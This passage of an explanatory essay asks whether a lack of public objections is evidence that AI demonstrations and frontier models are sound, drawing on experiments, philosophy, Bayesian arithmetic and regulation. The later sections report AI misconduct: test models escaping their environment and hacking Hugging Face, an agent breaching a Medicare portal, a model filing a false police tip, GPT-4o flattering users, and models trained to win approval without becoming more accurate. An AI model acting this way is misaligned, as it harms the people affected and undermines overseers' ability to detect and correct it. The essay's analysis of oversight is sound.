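The last column suggests why the effect occurs. If fact-checkers also stamp true headlines, people can tell that an unstamped headline hasn't been checked, and they no longer take the missing stamp as a sign that it's true. Participants' answers fit this explanation. When the only stamps said "FALSE", 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% when there were also "TRUE" stamps.

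David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational", and the second experiment supports this. Half of the 32 headlines each person saw were false. Twelve of those 16 were stamped, which left 16 true headlines and 4 false ones unstamped. An unstamped headline was therefore 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for the whole set. People were right to trust the unstamped headlines more, but this also led them to trust the four false ones more.

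Warnings could even do more harm than good. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that they raise average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines carry one, although the figures from the first experiment put the threshold nearer a quarter. They add that the effect may be smaller if people think fact-checkers have looked at very few headlines. That would be rational too, since a missing warning means little if hardly anyone is checking.

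Most of the later tests used labels that identify AI-generated content. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI-generated media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, found the same among 877 German Instagram users, but the increase was only 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. The increase seemed larger for genuine photographs than for unlabelled AI images, which would make the effect mostly harmless, but the study was too small to confirm the difference.

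In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge claims illustrated with pictures. Those who saw AI labels on some of the posts were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made pictures. They apparently took a missing label as reassurance about the claim itself. But a missing label can show at best that a person made the picture, and people often illustrate false claims with real photographs.

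*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, found that neither "AI-generated" nor "false" labels significantly changed how people rated the unlabelled headlines. Altay and Gilardi hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the German study. The implied truth effect is probably real, but it is small unless the warnings are hard to overlook.

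### From missing labels to missing objections

These experiments concern missing labels, and none showed people a demonstration with or without objections. The difference matters because a label comes from a checker with a stated rule. In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Nobody tells viewers of a launch video how many people, if any, have examined it.

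A missing objection could therefore have a weaker effect than a missing label, because nobody has promised to check, or a stronger one, because a million viewers may seem like a more thorough check than a few fact-checkers. Well-known corrections may work like the warnings. Someone who remembers how quickly people caught the errors in Google's Bard ad and the GPT-5 charts may assume that if a demonstration has no such story, people checked it and found no errors. This is a guess, though a plausible one.

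Other experiments come closer but don't establish whether people take silence as confirmation. The 1968 smoke experiment tested how people respond to others' visible calm, not to a lack of comments. Stöckel and colleagues found that people believed false posts less with a correcting comment than without one. The comment could have caused the whole difference by lowering belief, so the result doesn't show that silence raised it.

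A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people treat silence as evidence. Researchers could show two groups the same flawed demonstration without any objections, and say that five million people had watched it over the past month. They could tell one group that viewers had been free to comment and the other that comments were switched off. If people treat silence as evidence, the first group should trust the demonstration more. Both groups would be given the same view count, so popularity couldn't explain the difference.

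### What a missing note means on X

Data from X can show how often doubtful posts go without a visible correction. Users can reply to a post and ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a random tenth of the questions from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained that at least one person had questioned. They looked up what Community Notes had done about each post by October.

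Volunteers had written no note of any kind on 84.4% of the posts, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. Posts with a displayed note had received 5.3% of all the likes in the sample, so popular posts were a little more likely to have one. Of the ten subjects in the study, technology and AI had the highest share of posts with a displayed note, at 5.1%.

Many of the posts without a note were probably accurate. Grok labeled 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those labels were "true". Of the posts it labeled false, 7.0% had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it labeled true.

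Grok's verdicts can be wrong. When another AI system judged a sample of the posts, it agreed with about 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Some people tag Grok to mock the person who posted. An AI model classed about a quarter of the questions as insincere, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

A missing note is especially hard to interpret because X's code hides from the public any note saying that a post is not misleading, however well the note is rated. As a result, a post that several volunteers have checked and found accurate looks the same as one that nobody has checked. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes of this hidden kind on the questioned posts, more than a quarter of all the notes there, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than the notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings, against 50.0%).

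In March 2022, X stopped giving a status to notes that confirm a post, because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating these notes and says it plans to display them, but it doesn't yet. A displayed confirmation could lend credibility to a post that is misleading in context even though its main claim is accurate. But the stamp experiment suggests that displaying confirmations would make it clearer which posts nobody has checked.

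The people who asked Grok evidently didn't take the absence of a note as confirmation. When X eventually displayed a note, the first question had usually come before it, so these people had doubts even though the post looked unchallenged. The study can't show how many other readers were reassured by the absence of a note, because those readers left no record.

### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

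If a stranger says that the Eiffel Tower collapsed last week, most people will reply that they would have heard about it. That reply is sensible, even though logic textbooks often treat this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, because a lack of evidence for a claim doesn't prove it false. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* examines what separates good inferences of this kind from bad ones, starting from an account by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg.

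Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, ties the answer to what he calls *epistemic coverage*, which is roughly how well the people someone relies on keep them informed about a subject. The inference is reasonable if these conditions hold:

1. There is a source, such as the news media, that covers the subject.
2. The source would find out if the claim were true.
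3. It would report what it found.
4. It has had enough time to do so.
5. The report would have reached the person who is drawing the inference.

All five hold for the Eiffel Tower. If a stranger says that their neighbour's cat is ill, none of them holds, and the fact that nobody else has mentioned the cat is no reason to doubt the claim.

A viewer who assumes that an error in a demonstration would have come to light by now is making the same inference. The first condition is a problem because nobody assigns viewers to check Bing's figures the way a newspaper assigns reporters to cover a city council. For anything technical, the viewer also depends on experts whom they can't name and who may not be watching. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* connects laypeople's general dependence on experts to Goldberg's account.

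Coverage by an audience is also unstable, because if every viewer leaves the checking to others, nobody checks. A newspaper avoids this problem by paying reporters to look whether or not they expect to find anything.

The fifth condition can fail even when the others hold. Philosophers call a social network that leaves out relevant sources an *epistemic bubble*. Someone who follows only AI enthusiasts may hear no objections to a demonstration even after specialists elsewhere have explained its errors. For example, most of the people who watched the GPT-5 launch never saw the technical discussion of the model's faulty explanation of lift.

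Goldberg's inference can also work against the first person who objects. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects it with Douglas Walton's theory of when people may treat an argument as closed, and describes how it helps to justify dismissing surprising claims. Dismissing them saves a lot of time, since most startling rumours are false. But the first objection to any error is also a surprising claim, because nobody else has objected. When Dmitri Brereton published his list of Bing's errors, a sceptic could have replied that the financial press would have noticed wrong figures for Gap. The right response would have been to ask who in the financial press had compared the figures with Gap's report.

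### Does silence signal agreement?

Goldberg's argument treats silence as evidence about the world. Philosophers also disagree about whether silent people have expressed a view. The question comes up whenever somebody defends a demonstration by saying millions watched it and nobody complained, as if the viewers had endorsed it.

Philip Pettit argued in a 1994 essay, *Enfranchising Silence*, that silence can count as approval where people are free to speak, because others may reasonably assume that anyone who disapproved would say so. Silence can't be read this way where people face punishment for speaking. Pettit presented the ability to communicate by staying silent as a benefit of free speech.

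Goldberg defended a related presumption about conversations in *Conversational Pressure* (2020). When someone makes an assertion in a cooperative conversation, the others know the speaker will rely on their reactions, so a listener who rejects the claim is expected to show it. The speaker is therefore entitled to presume that a silent listener accepts the claim, unless something else explains the silence, such as fear or having had no chance to reply.

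In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), Jennifer Lackey rejects the presumption that silence signals acceptance. She argues that people keep quiet for many reasons other than agreement, and that objecting has much worse consequences for some people than for others. A junior employee who contradicts a director in a meeting risks more than another director would. Reading silence as acceptance would therefore attribute views most unfairly to the people least able to correct the impression.

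Lackey thinks people have a duty to object to false claims, but in *The Duty to Object* (2020) she compares it to the duty to give to charity, which depends on a person's position and on what others are doing. She suggests that the duty belongs to groups rather than individuals. If ten people in a room notice a mistake and none mentions it, the group has failed in its duty, but no particular member has necessarily done wrong. On this view, a person can stay silent without agreeing with the claim or neglecting a duty, perhaps because someone better placed seemed likely to speak.

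Goldberg and Lackey disagree largely about how often people stay silent for reasons other than agreement. Goldberg allows for exceptions, so his presumption is useful only if they are rare. Lackey's position better fits what is known about social media, given how reluctant Vithanage's students were to dispute posts.

The two philosophers should reach the same answer about most viewers of a demonstration. A person watching a launch video on a phone isn't in a conversation with OpenAI, and OpenAI isn't waiting for their reaction. Having something better to do is enough to explain their silence. Pettit's condition isn't enough here either, because viewers may be free to object and still have no opinion to express.

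One person's silence can be better evidence than the silence of a million strangers. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems relied on labels from Thomas Bloom's website. If Bloom had read the post, discussed it with other people and never questioned it, readers could fairly have concluded that he accepted it, because he knew the subject, could reply in a few words and had an obvious reason to care.

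Even real agreement wouldn't make a demonstration correct. Bing's figure of 5.9% for Gap's operating margin would have been wrong even if every viewer had believed it. But silence can be good evidence that a demonstration is correct, even when almost nobody has formed an opinion, as long as at least one person would have found an error and made it known. The value of silence therefore depends less on what the silent viewers think than on how likely someone was to find and report an error.

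### How much evidence is silence?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an exact answer. Let *p* be the probability that a demonstration has a flaw, as judged before listening for objections. Let *d* be the probability that the viewer would have heard an objection to the flaw by now if there were one, and let *f* be the probability that the viewer would have heard a mistaken objection if the demonstration were sound.

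There are two ways for the viewer to hear nothing. The demonstration may be flawed without drawing an audible objection, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it may be sound without drawing an audible false alarm, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The probability of a flaw given silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(flaw | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

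For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 demonstrations are flawed and that nobody objects to the 700 sound ones. If 90% of the flawed demonstrations draw an audible objection, the other 30 do not, so a demonstration that draws no objection has a 30 in 730 chance of being flawed, or 4%. If only 10% of the flawed demonstrations draw an objection, 270 do not, and the chance is 270 in 970, or 28%. The viewer hears the same silence in both cases, but in the second it lowers the probability of a flaw by only two percentage points, from 30% to 28%.

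The answer also depends on how likely a flaw was in the first place:

| Chance that a flaw draws an audible objection (*d*) | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 78% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |

The right-hand column is for claims that are hard to believe, such as Sakana's announcement of programs that ran up to 100 times faster. Even if people would catch 90% of the flaws in such claims, an unchallenged one still has a 29% chance of being wrong.

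False alarms make silence less informative. If half of the 700 sound demonstrations drew an audible false alarm, 350 would remain in the silent group. With *d* at 90%, the chance that a silent demonstration is flawed would rise from 4% to 8%. If people objected to half of the flawed demonstrations and half of the sound ones, the viewer would learn nothing from silence.

Silence could even be evidence of an error if sound demonstrations drew more objections than flawed ones. That might happen if real breakthroughs attracted many skeptics and nobody paid attention to a dull demonstration with a wrong number.

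People easily forget that an objection must be heard to count toward *d*. In the first section's invented example of a lookup error seen by a million people, the chance that anyone objected was 86%, but the chance of an audible objection was only 18%. If *p* is 30%, a viewer who merely hasn't heard of a problem should still put the chance of a flaw at 26%. A viewer who searches for objections and would find any that exist can lower it to 6%. A few minutes of searching can therefore turn silence from weak evidence into fairly good evidence, even if the viewer never checks the demonstration.

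Assuming Grok's verdicts are correct, 48.6% of the posts on X that received a verdict were false (*p* = 0.486). X displayed a note on 7.0% of the false posts (*d* = 0.07) and 1.6% of the true ones (*f* = 0.016). The probability that a post without a displayed note is false is therefore 47.2%, barely lower than the overall 48.6%. A displayed note is much more informative, since it raises the probability to about 81%.

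The 81% may be too low. Wack and Warren found that over a third of the displayed notes on posts Grok called true concerned framing, missing context or side details and didn't dispute the main claim, so those notes weren't exactly false alarms. But correcting for this would hardly change the figure for silence, because *f* is already close to zero. On X, people should take a displayed note seriously and give almost no weight to the absence of one.

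### A chart, a profit margin and a browser

No comparable numbers exist for viral demonstrations, but Goldberg's conditions can help in guessing *d*. The table applies them to three errors, one of each kind, based on earlier cases. The first is a hypothetical chart with mismatched bars, shown at a launch as famous as GPT-5's. The second is Bing's figure for Gap, as it stood three days after the event. The third is a hypothetical version of the Cursor case, in which the company released only a video and a blog post about its browser and kept the code private.

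| | Mismatched bars, after a week | Gap's operating margin, after three days | Browser that doesn't compile, code kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone cover it? | Everyone watching can | Analysts follow Gap, but not Bing's summaries of it | Nobody outside Cursor |
| Would they find out? | Almost certainly | Only by looking up a number that seems fine | No |
| Would they report it? | Yes, because it is easy and funny | Probably | Employees have reasons not to |
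| Have they had time? | Yes | Probably not | More time wouldn't help outsiders |
| Would the viewer hear? | Probably | Only if the news media picked it up | There would be nothing to hear |
| Guess at *d* | 95% | 20% | 0 |
| Chance of the flaw, given silence (*p* = 30%, *f* = 0) | 2% | 26% | 30% |

The guess of 95% is for a very famous launch. The baseball map's stop in the Gulf of Mexico was also a surface error, but fewer people seem to have heard about it, so silence about a map like that would be weaker evidence that it was correct.

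Viewers' silence about a chart is also evidence only against errors they can see in it. If the bars on the GPT-5 slide with wrong numbers had matched those numbers, viewers could have found the error only by looking up the correct figures, and a week without complaints would have been much weaker evidence that the slide was right.

For the Gap figure, time matters more than anything else in the table. Brereton published his list six days after the event, so on the third day it was too soon to assume that any errors would have been reported. But waiting helps only while people are still looking. If hardly anyone examines a demonstration after its first week, *d* stops rising, and a year of silence is only slightly stronger evidence than a week.

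If outsiders had no way to check the browser, *d* would be zero and silence would leave the viewer's initial probability of a flaw unchanged, whether ten people watched the video or six million. Cursor did publish its code, though, and a developer reported the failed builds two days after the blog post. If publishing the code gave a flaw even a 50% chance of coming to light, silence would have lowered the probability from 30% to 18%. Silence is therefore better evidence for a company that has published its code than for one that hasn't.

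A real demonstration could have any of these flaws, and silence is stronger evidence against some than others. Suppose that a demonstration has a 10% chance each of containing a surface error, a lookup error or a hidden flaw, and never has more than one of them. Under the guesses in the table, silence lowers the total chance of a flaw from 30% to 21%. A viewer should then worry mainly about lookup errors and hidden flaws, which make up 43% and 54% of the remaining risk. Surface errors fall from a third of the risk to about 3%.

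## Can public scrutiny oversee frontier AI systems?

People who watch a launch video can judge only what the company chose to show. Once the company releases the system, anyone can try it on other tasks and find flaws that no viewer could. This matters most for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their mistakes can do the most harm.

### The case for public scrutiny

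Raymond's many-eyes argument fits users of a chatbot better than viewers of an ad. A million users bring many different problems to a chatbot, so together they test much more of it than its developer's staff can, while viewers of an ad all see the same clip.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have a 1% chance of seeing it. In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the dangerous advice would appear about 500 times a week. If only 1% of the people who received it complained, there would still be a 99% chance of at least one complaint in the first week.

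Developers make a similar argument for releasing systems gradually. In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that the best way to handle the challenges of deployment was a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the company's tests "won't catch everything" and says real-world use helps the company spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

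Companies also have a commercial reason to release early, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that users find a flaw by being exposed to it. In the example, about 500 people get dangerous advice in the week it takes to produce a handful of complaints. Exposing that many people may be acceptable when the flaw is that a chatbot is too chatty, but not when the chatbot helps people make weapons.

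### What California's law makes public

Outsiders can also check what companies write about their systems, and some of that writing is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, although some provisions start later, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million have the most duties. They must:

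1. publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
2. publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved;
3. make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about following the framework;
4. report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

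A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

These duties give critics something specific to check. If a company writes that it will run a certain test before every release, anyone can look for the result, and a false statement can be against the law. But companies only have to publish summaries, and they can black out details to protect trade secrets or security. A reader who doubts an assessment usually can't repeat it, just as nobody could have confirmed Sakana's error if the company had kept its programs private.

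The law doesn't rely mainly on the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws could be short-lived, since Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws.

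### How users caught GPT-4o's flattery

The best-known success of public scrutiny came before SB 53. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

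OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, its staff had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but users noticed it anyway.

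OpenAI's account is unusually useful because it also describes what the company knew before the release:

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
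| Specific test for flattery | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI sided with the users who approved of the update over the experts who were uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". User approval had probably also helped cause the problem, because the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, since people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

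So users' approval in the trial was misleading, but their complaints identified the problem within days. One explanation is that a trial measures the average reaction, while a small minority can cause a scandal. If 95% of users mildly prefer a flattering model and 5% are appalled, the trial results look good. But 5% of 500 million is 25 million people, and some of them will post screenshots. It's also easier to notice a chatbot flattering somebody else, because a person whose business plan it calls brilliant may agree.

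OpenAI's published rules also helped the critics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The document has a section on not being sycophantic. Without it, OpenAI could have presented the change as a matter of taste.

Outsiders were less able to work out the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and pointed to a change in wording that might have been responsible. If OpenAI's account is right, the main cause was in the training, which users could not inspect, so like Raymond's software users they could report only symptoms.

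The flaw was also unusually easy to notice because it appeared suddenly, in ordinary conversations, in a product that people used every day and could compare with the week before. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before the update. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month, each conversation might have seemed fine, and users might never have had a screenshot striking enough to start a protest.

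### Do people vote for the correct answer?

Approval has a more formal role in the rankings that AI companies like to quote. On Chatbot Arena, the most influential of these, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into one score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors. If the scores of models A and B are *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, the predicted chance that A wins is

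1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring model more likely to win. The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared. If A beats B by odds of two to one, and B beats C by two to one, then A should beat C by four to one, or 80% of the time.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked such predictions against 1.8 million votes and found them somewhat off for closely related models. For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of its decisive contests with the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking, so the arithmetic is reasonably sound.

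Companies can do more damage to a ranking by choosing what to enter. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. With that many attempts, the best score will be partly luck.

Even an honest ranking measures which answers people prefer, so a less accurate model can rank higher. Suppose that model A is wrong on 10% of questions and model B on 20%, and that their errors are independent. B has a friendlier style, so voters choose it 60% of the time unless they notice that exactly one of the answers is wrong, in which case they choose the correct one. If they notice 30% of such cases, B wins 58% of the votes. B would still win 52% if they noticed every case, because the models are both right or both wrong on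 74% of the questions, and voters choose B on 60% of those.

Real voters aren't that easily swayed on every subject. Chatbot Arena's creators found that its votes agreed with expert judgement, as one would expect if voters can often tell good answers from bad ones. But many questions on such sites have no single correct answer, so it's hard to say how often the crowd picks a wrong answer.

In an experiment presented at a 2025 conference, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win people's approval on two tasks that did have correct answers, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. They then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Training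 the models to win approval had made approval weaker evidence of correctness.

The participants had little time and would probably have done better with more. But voters on a public site can also leave after a few seconds, and companies that want a high ranking have a reason to train their models for what those voters like.

For long, technical work, voters may rely on appearances even more. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 779 people uploaded their own data and compared complete analyses by two unnamed AI models. They cast 2,038 votes and most often explained their choice by saying that one analysis was "more complete". Analyses that took longer to produce, or had more figures and tables, were more likely to win, even after the researchers adjusted for which models wrote them.

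Sun and colleagues then showed 500 of the pairs to three AI judges. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the AI judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The AI judges put more weight on validation and on whether the numbers were consistent. This suggests that winning people's votes is weak evidence that somebody checked the statistics. The AI judges weren't necessarily right, though, since nobody checked the analyses against a correct answer, and a user may have good reasons to want more charts.

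People do care about accuracy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), 49% of 1,500 people who described in their own words how an AI should behave asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for almost anything else. But some of them meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A vote for one answer over another doesn't record which of these the voter had in mind, or whether they were thinking about truth at all.

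### What the public cannot see

Users and voters judge the answers they see. Companies also use their models internally, often before release, and some of those models act on other people's websites and computers. The public sees none of this unless somebody reports it.

SB 53 does little to change that. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, but the law exempts these summaries and the company's incident reports from public records requests. Beginning in January 2027, the state will produce an annual summary of incidents with the identifying details removed. Members of the public can report an incident, but only if they already know about it.

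Many serious events aren't reportable. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in didn't meet the threshold in SB 53, the California law. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

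People learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the public shouldn't have to depend on the company for disclosure. In November, California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release from the state's attorney general, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. If that is true, even officials with legal powers struggled to find out what had happened.

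Such events can also stay unknown for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out only in September, when OpenAI told it about the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

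In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that detecting and reporting this took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". The model had been publicly available since 2025, but its millions of users could not see what a copy was doing during Anthropic's own work.

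The tip also shows that people can see an AI's output without knowing there is anything to report. It was marked as spam, which was a sensible way to treat a worthless tip. Nobody could tell from the tip alone that an AI agent had gone somewhere it shouldn't have, and only Anthropic had the records that connected the tip to what the agent did.

In both cases the delay was many times longer than the three days people took to recognize GPT-4o's flattery. Outsiders had almost no chance of finding and reporting either event, so the public should not be blamed for the delay, and its silence during those months should not be taken as reassurance.

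A reporting deadline would only partly help. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. The law also requires companies to send most reports to California, which would do little to help an Australian agency.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and introduce "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations without the findings, so the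 public can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

California may go further. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed state-written safety standards, wider incident reporting, compulsory independent oversight and the power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these is law yet, but all would shift responsibility from volunteers towards people whose job is to check.

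### Why better systems may be harder to judge

As AI systems improve, the public may become worse at overseeing even what it can see. Better systems make fewer errors that anyone can spot, such as miscounted letters or a baseball stadium in the sea. This is good in itself, but obvious errors also warn people to be careful, and a larger share of the remaining errors can be found only by an expert or through a long search.

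Better systems also do more work. The table gives an invented example in which a new model makes errors one-fifth as often as an old one, but people use it for ten times as many tasks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors an ordinary user could spot | 8 | 2 |
| Errors an ordinary user could not spot | 2 | 18 |

Users see two errors where they used to see eight, and may reasonably feel that the model has become four times as reliable. It has become five times as reliable per task, but the number of errors they can't see has risen ninefold, from two to 18. Whether the world is better off depends on how much those 18 errors matter compared with the value of 900 more tasks.

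People may never read most of this work. Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need over 2,500 hours to read them, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Some work is also too specialized for almost anyone to check. A new mathematical proof may have only a few dozen competent readers. For work like this, an audience of a million includes few more people who could spot an error than an audience of a thousand specialists.

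Greater AI capability needn't weaken lay scrutiny when a result is easy to test. A person who can't follow a proof can still run a program that checks it, and a person who can't read code can notice that an app crashes. Scrutiny is weakest when the work is long, plausible and hard to test, such as a legal analysis or a business forecast whose errors may not show for years.

### Can the public use AI to check AI?

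If AI produces more work than people can read, they could ask another AI to check it. Many people on X already ask Grok whether posts are true. An AI doesn't get bored partway through a long document, and it can apply some expert knowledge that the person asking lacks. It could have checked every figure Bing gave for Gap, including the ones that looked fine. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test found a larger share of planted errors than the medical journal's human reviewers found in a separate test.

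This is a strong reply to the worry about skill and time. Lay scrutiny could even improve as AI improves, if checking gets easier more quickly than the work gets more complicated. Sun and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since the AI judges seemed to be swayed less by charts and more by whether the numbers agreed.

But AI checkers have some of the same weaknesses as the systems they check. Litvak's AI reviewers, for example, shared blind spots. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured answers for their length or position on the page. When an AI raises hundreds of objections, a person still has to decide which are false alarms, and that person may again lack the expertise. A company's unreleased model may also be stronger than any system the public can use to check it.

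AI checkers also can't make up for a lack of access. A volunteer with an excellent AI model could have read everything OpenAI published in July 2026 without learning about the Medicare breach, because the evidence was in private records and OpenAI hadn't yet told anyone in Australia.

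## Which forms of checking find what the public misses?

Volunteers couldn't have discovered the Medicare breach, but someone with permission to read OpenAI's internal records might have. *Structured checking* gives named people or tools a duty to check, the access they need and a way to report their findings. Its forms differ in which of these they provide and in what the checkers earn.

| Form of checking | Who has to check | What they can examine | What they earn | Can they publish? |
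|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code and records | Nobody | Whatever the company released | Nothing | Yes |
| Proof checker plus experts | The experts | The whole proof | Often nothing | Yes |
| Hand grading | Staff who do the same work | The AI's output | Their usual salary | Yes |
| Error bounty | Hired reviewers, or nobody in particular | A paper or program, often with its data or code | A fee, a reward per error, or both | Usually |
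| AI error finder | Whoever runs it | Whatever they give it | – | Yes |
| Evaluators inside a company | The evaluators | Some internal models and records | Often nothing from the company | Yes, but the company can redact |

The first row isn't structured checking by itself, because nobody is required to look. But most of the other forms work much better when a company has published something to examine.

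### Evidence that anyone can rerun

Cursor released its browser's code without naming a version that worked, and developers argued for days about whether it compiled. A company could prevent most such arguments by publishing the following with a demonstration:

- the code or other output, with instructions and the exact version that the company tested;
- the full, unedited transcript, including everything a person typed along the way;
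- the number of attempts, and how the company chose the one it showed.

A genuine success can still mislead viewers who don't know how many attempts were made. Suppose an AI agent completes a task 5% of the time. If the company runs it 50 times, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to film, and the video will look just like one from an agent that never fails. A full transcript of the successful run wouldn't reveal the low success rate, since nothing in that run went wrong.

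A company could also undercount its attempts by leaving out runs it stopped early or runs that used an older prompt. Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering a trial publicly before it starts. An AI company could announce the task and the number of attempts in advance.

Publication can correct a claim even if no outsider finds an error. OpenAI announced on a press call that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It later released a paper and a computer-checkable version of the argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that this material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

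Companies can reasonably object that some code is commercially valuable and some transcripts are dangerous. Most critics also couldn't afford to repeat a week of work by 2,000 agents. But checking a result often costs far less than producing it. Outsiders could test the browser, for example, with a few commands.

Critics who repeat a demonstration should run it more than once, because a model can give a different answer each time. One failure proves little, but a system that succeeds half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row.

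### What does a proof checker leave to people?

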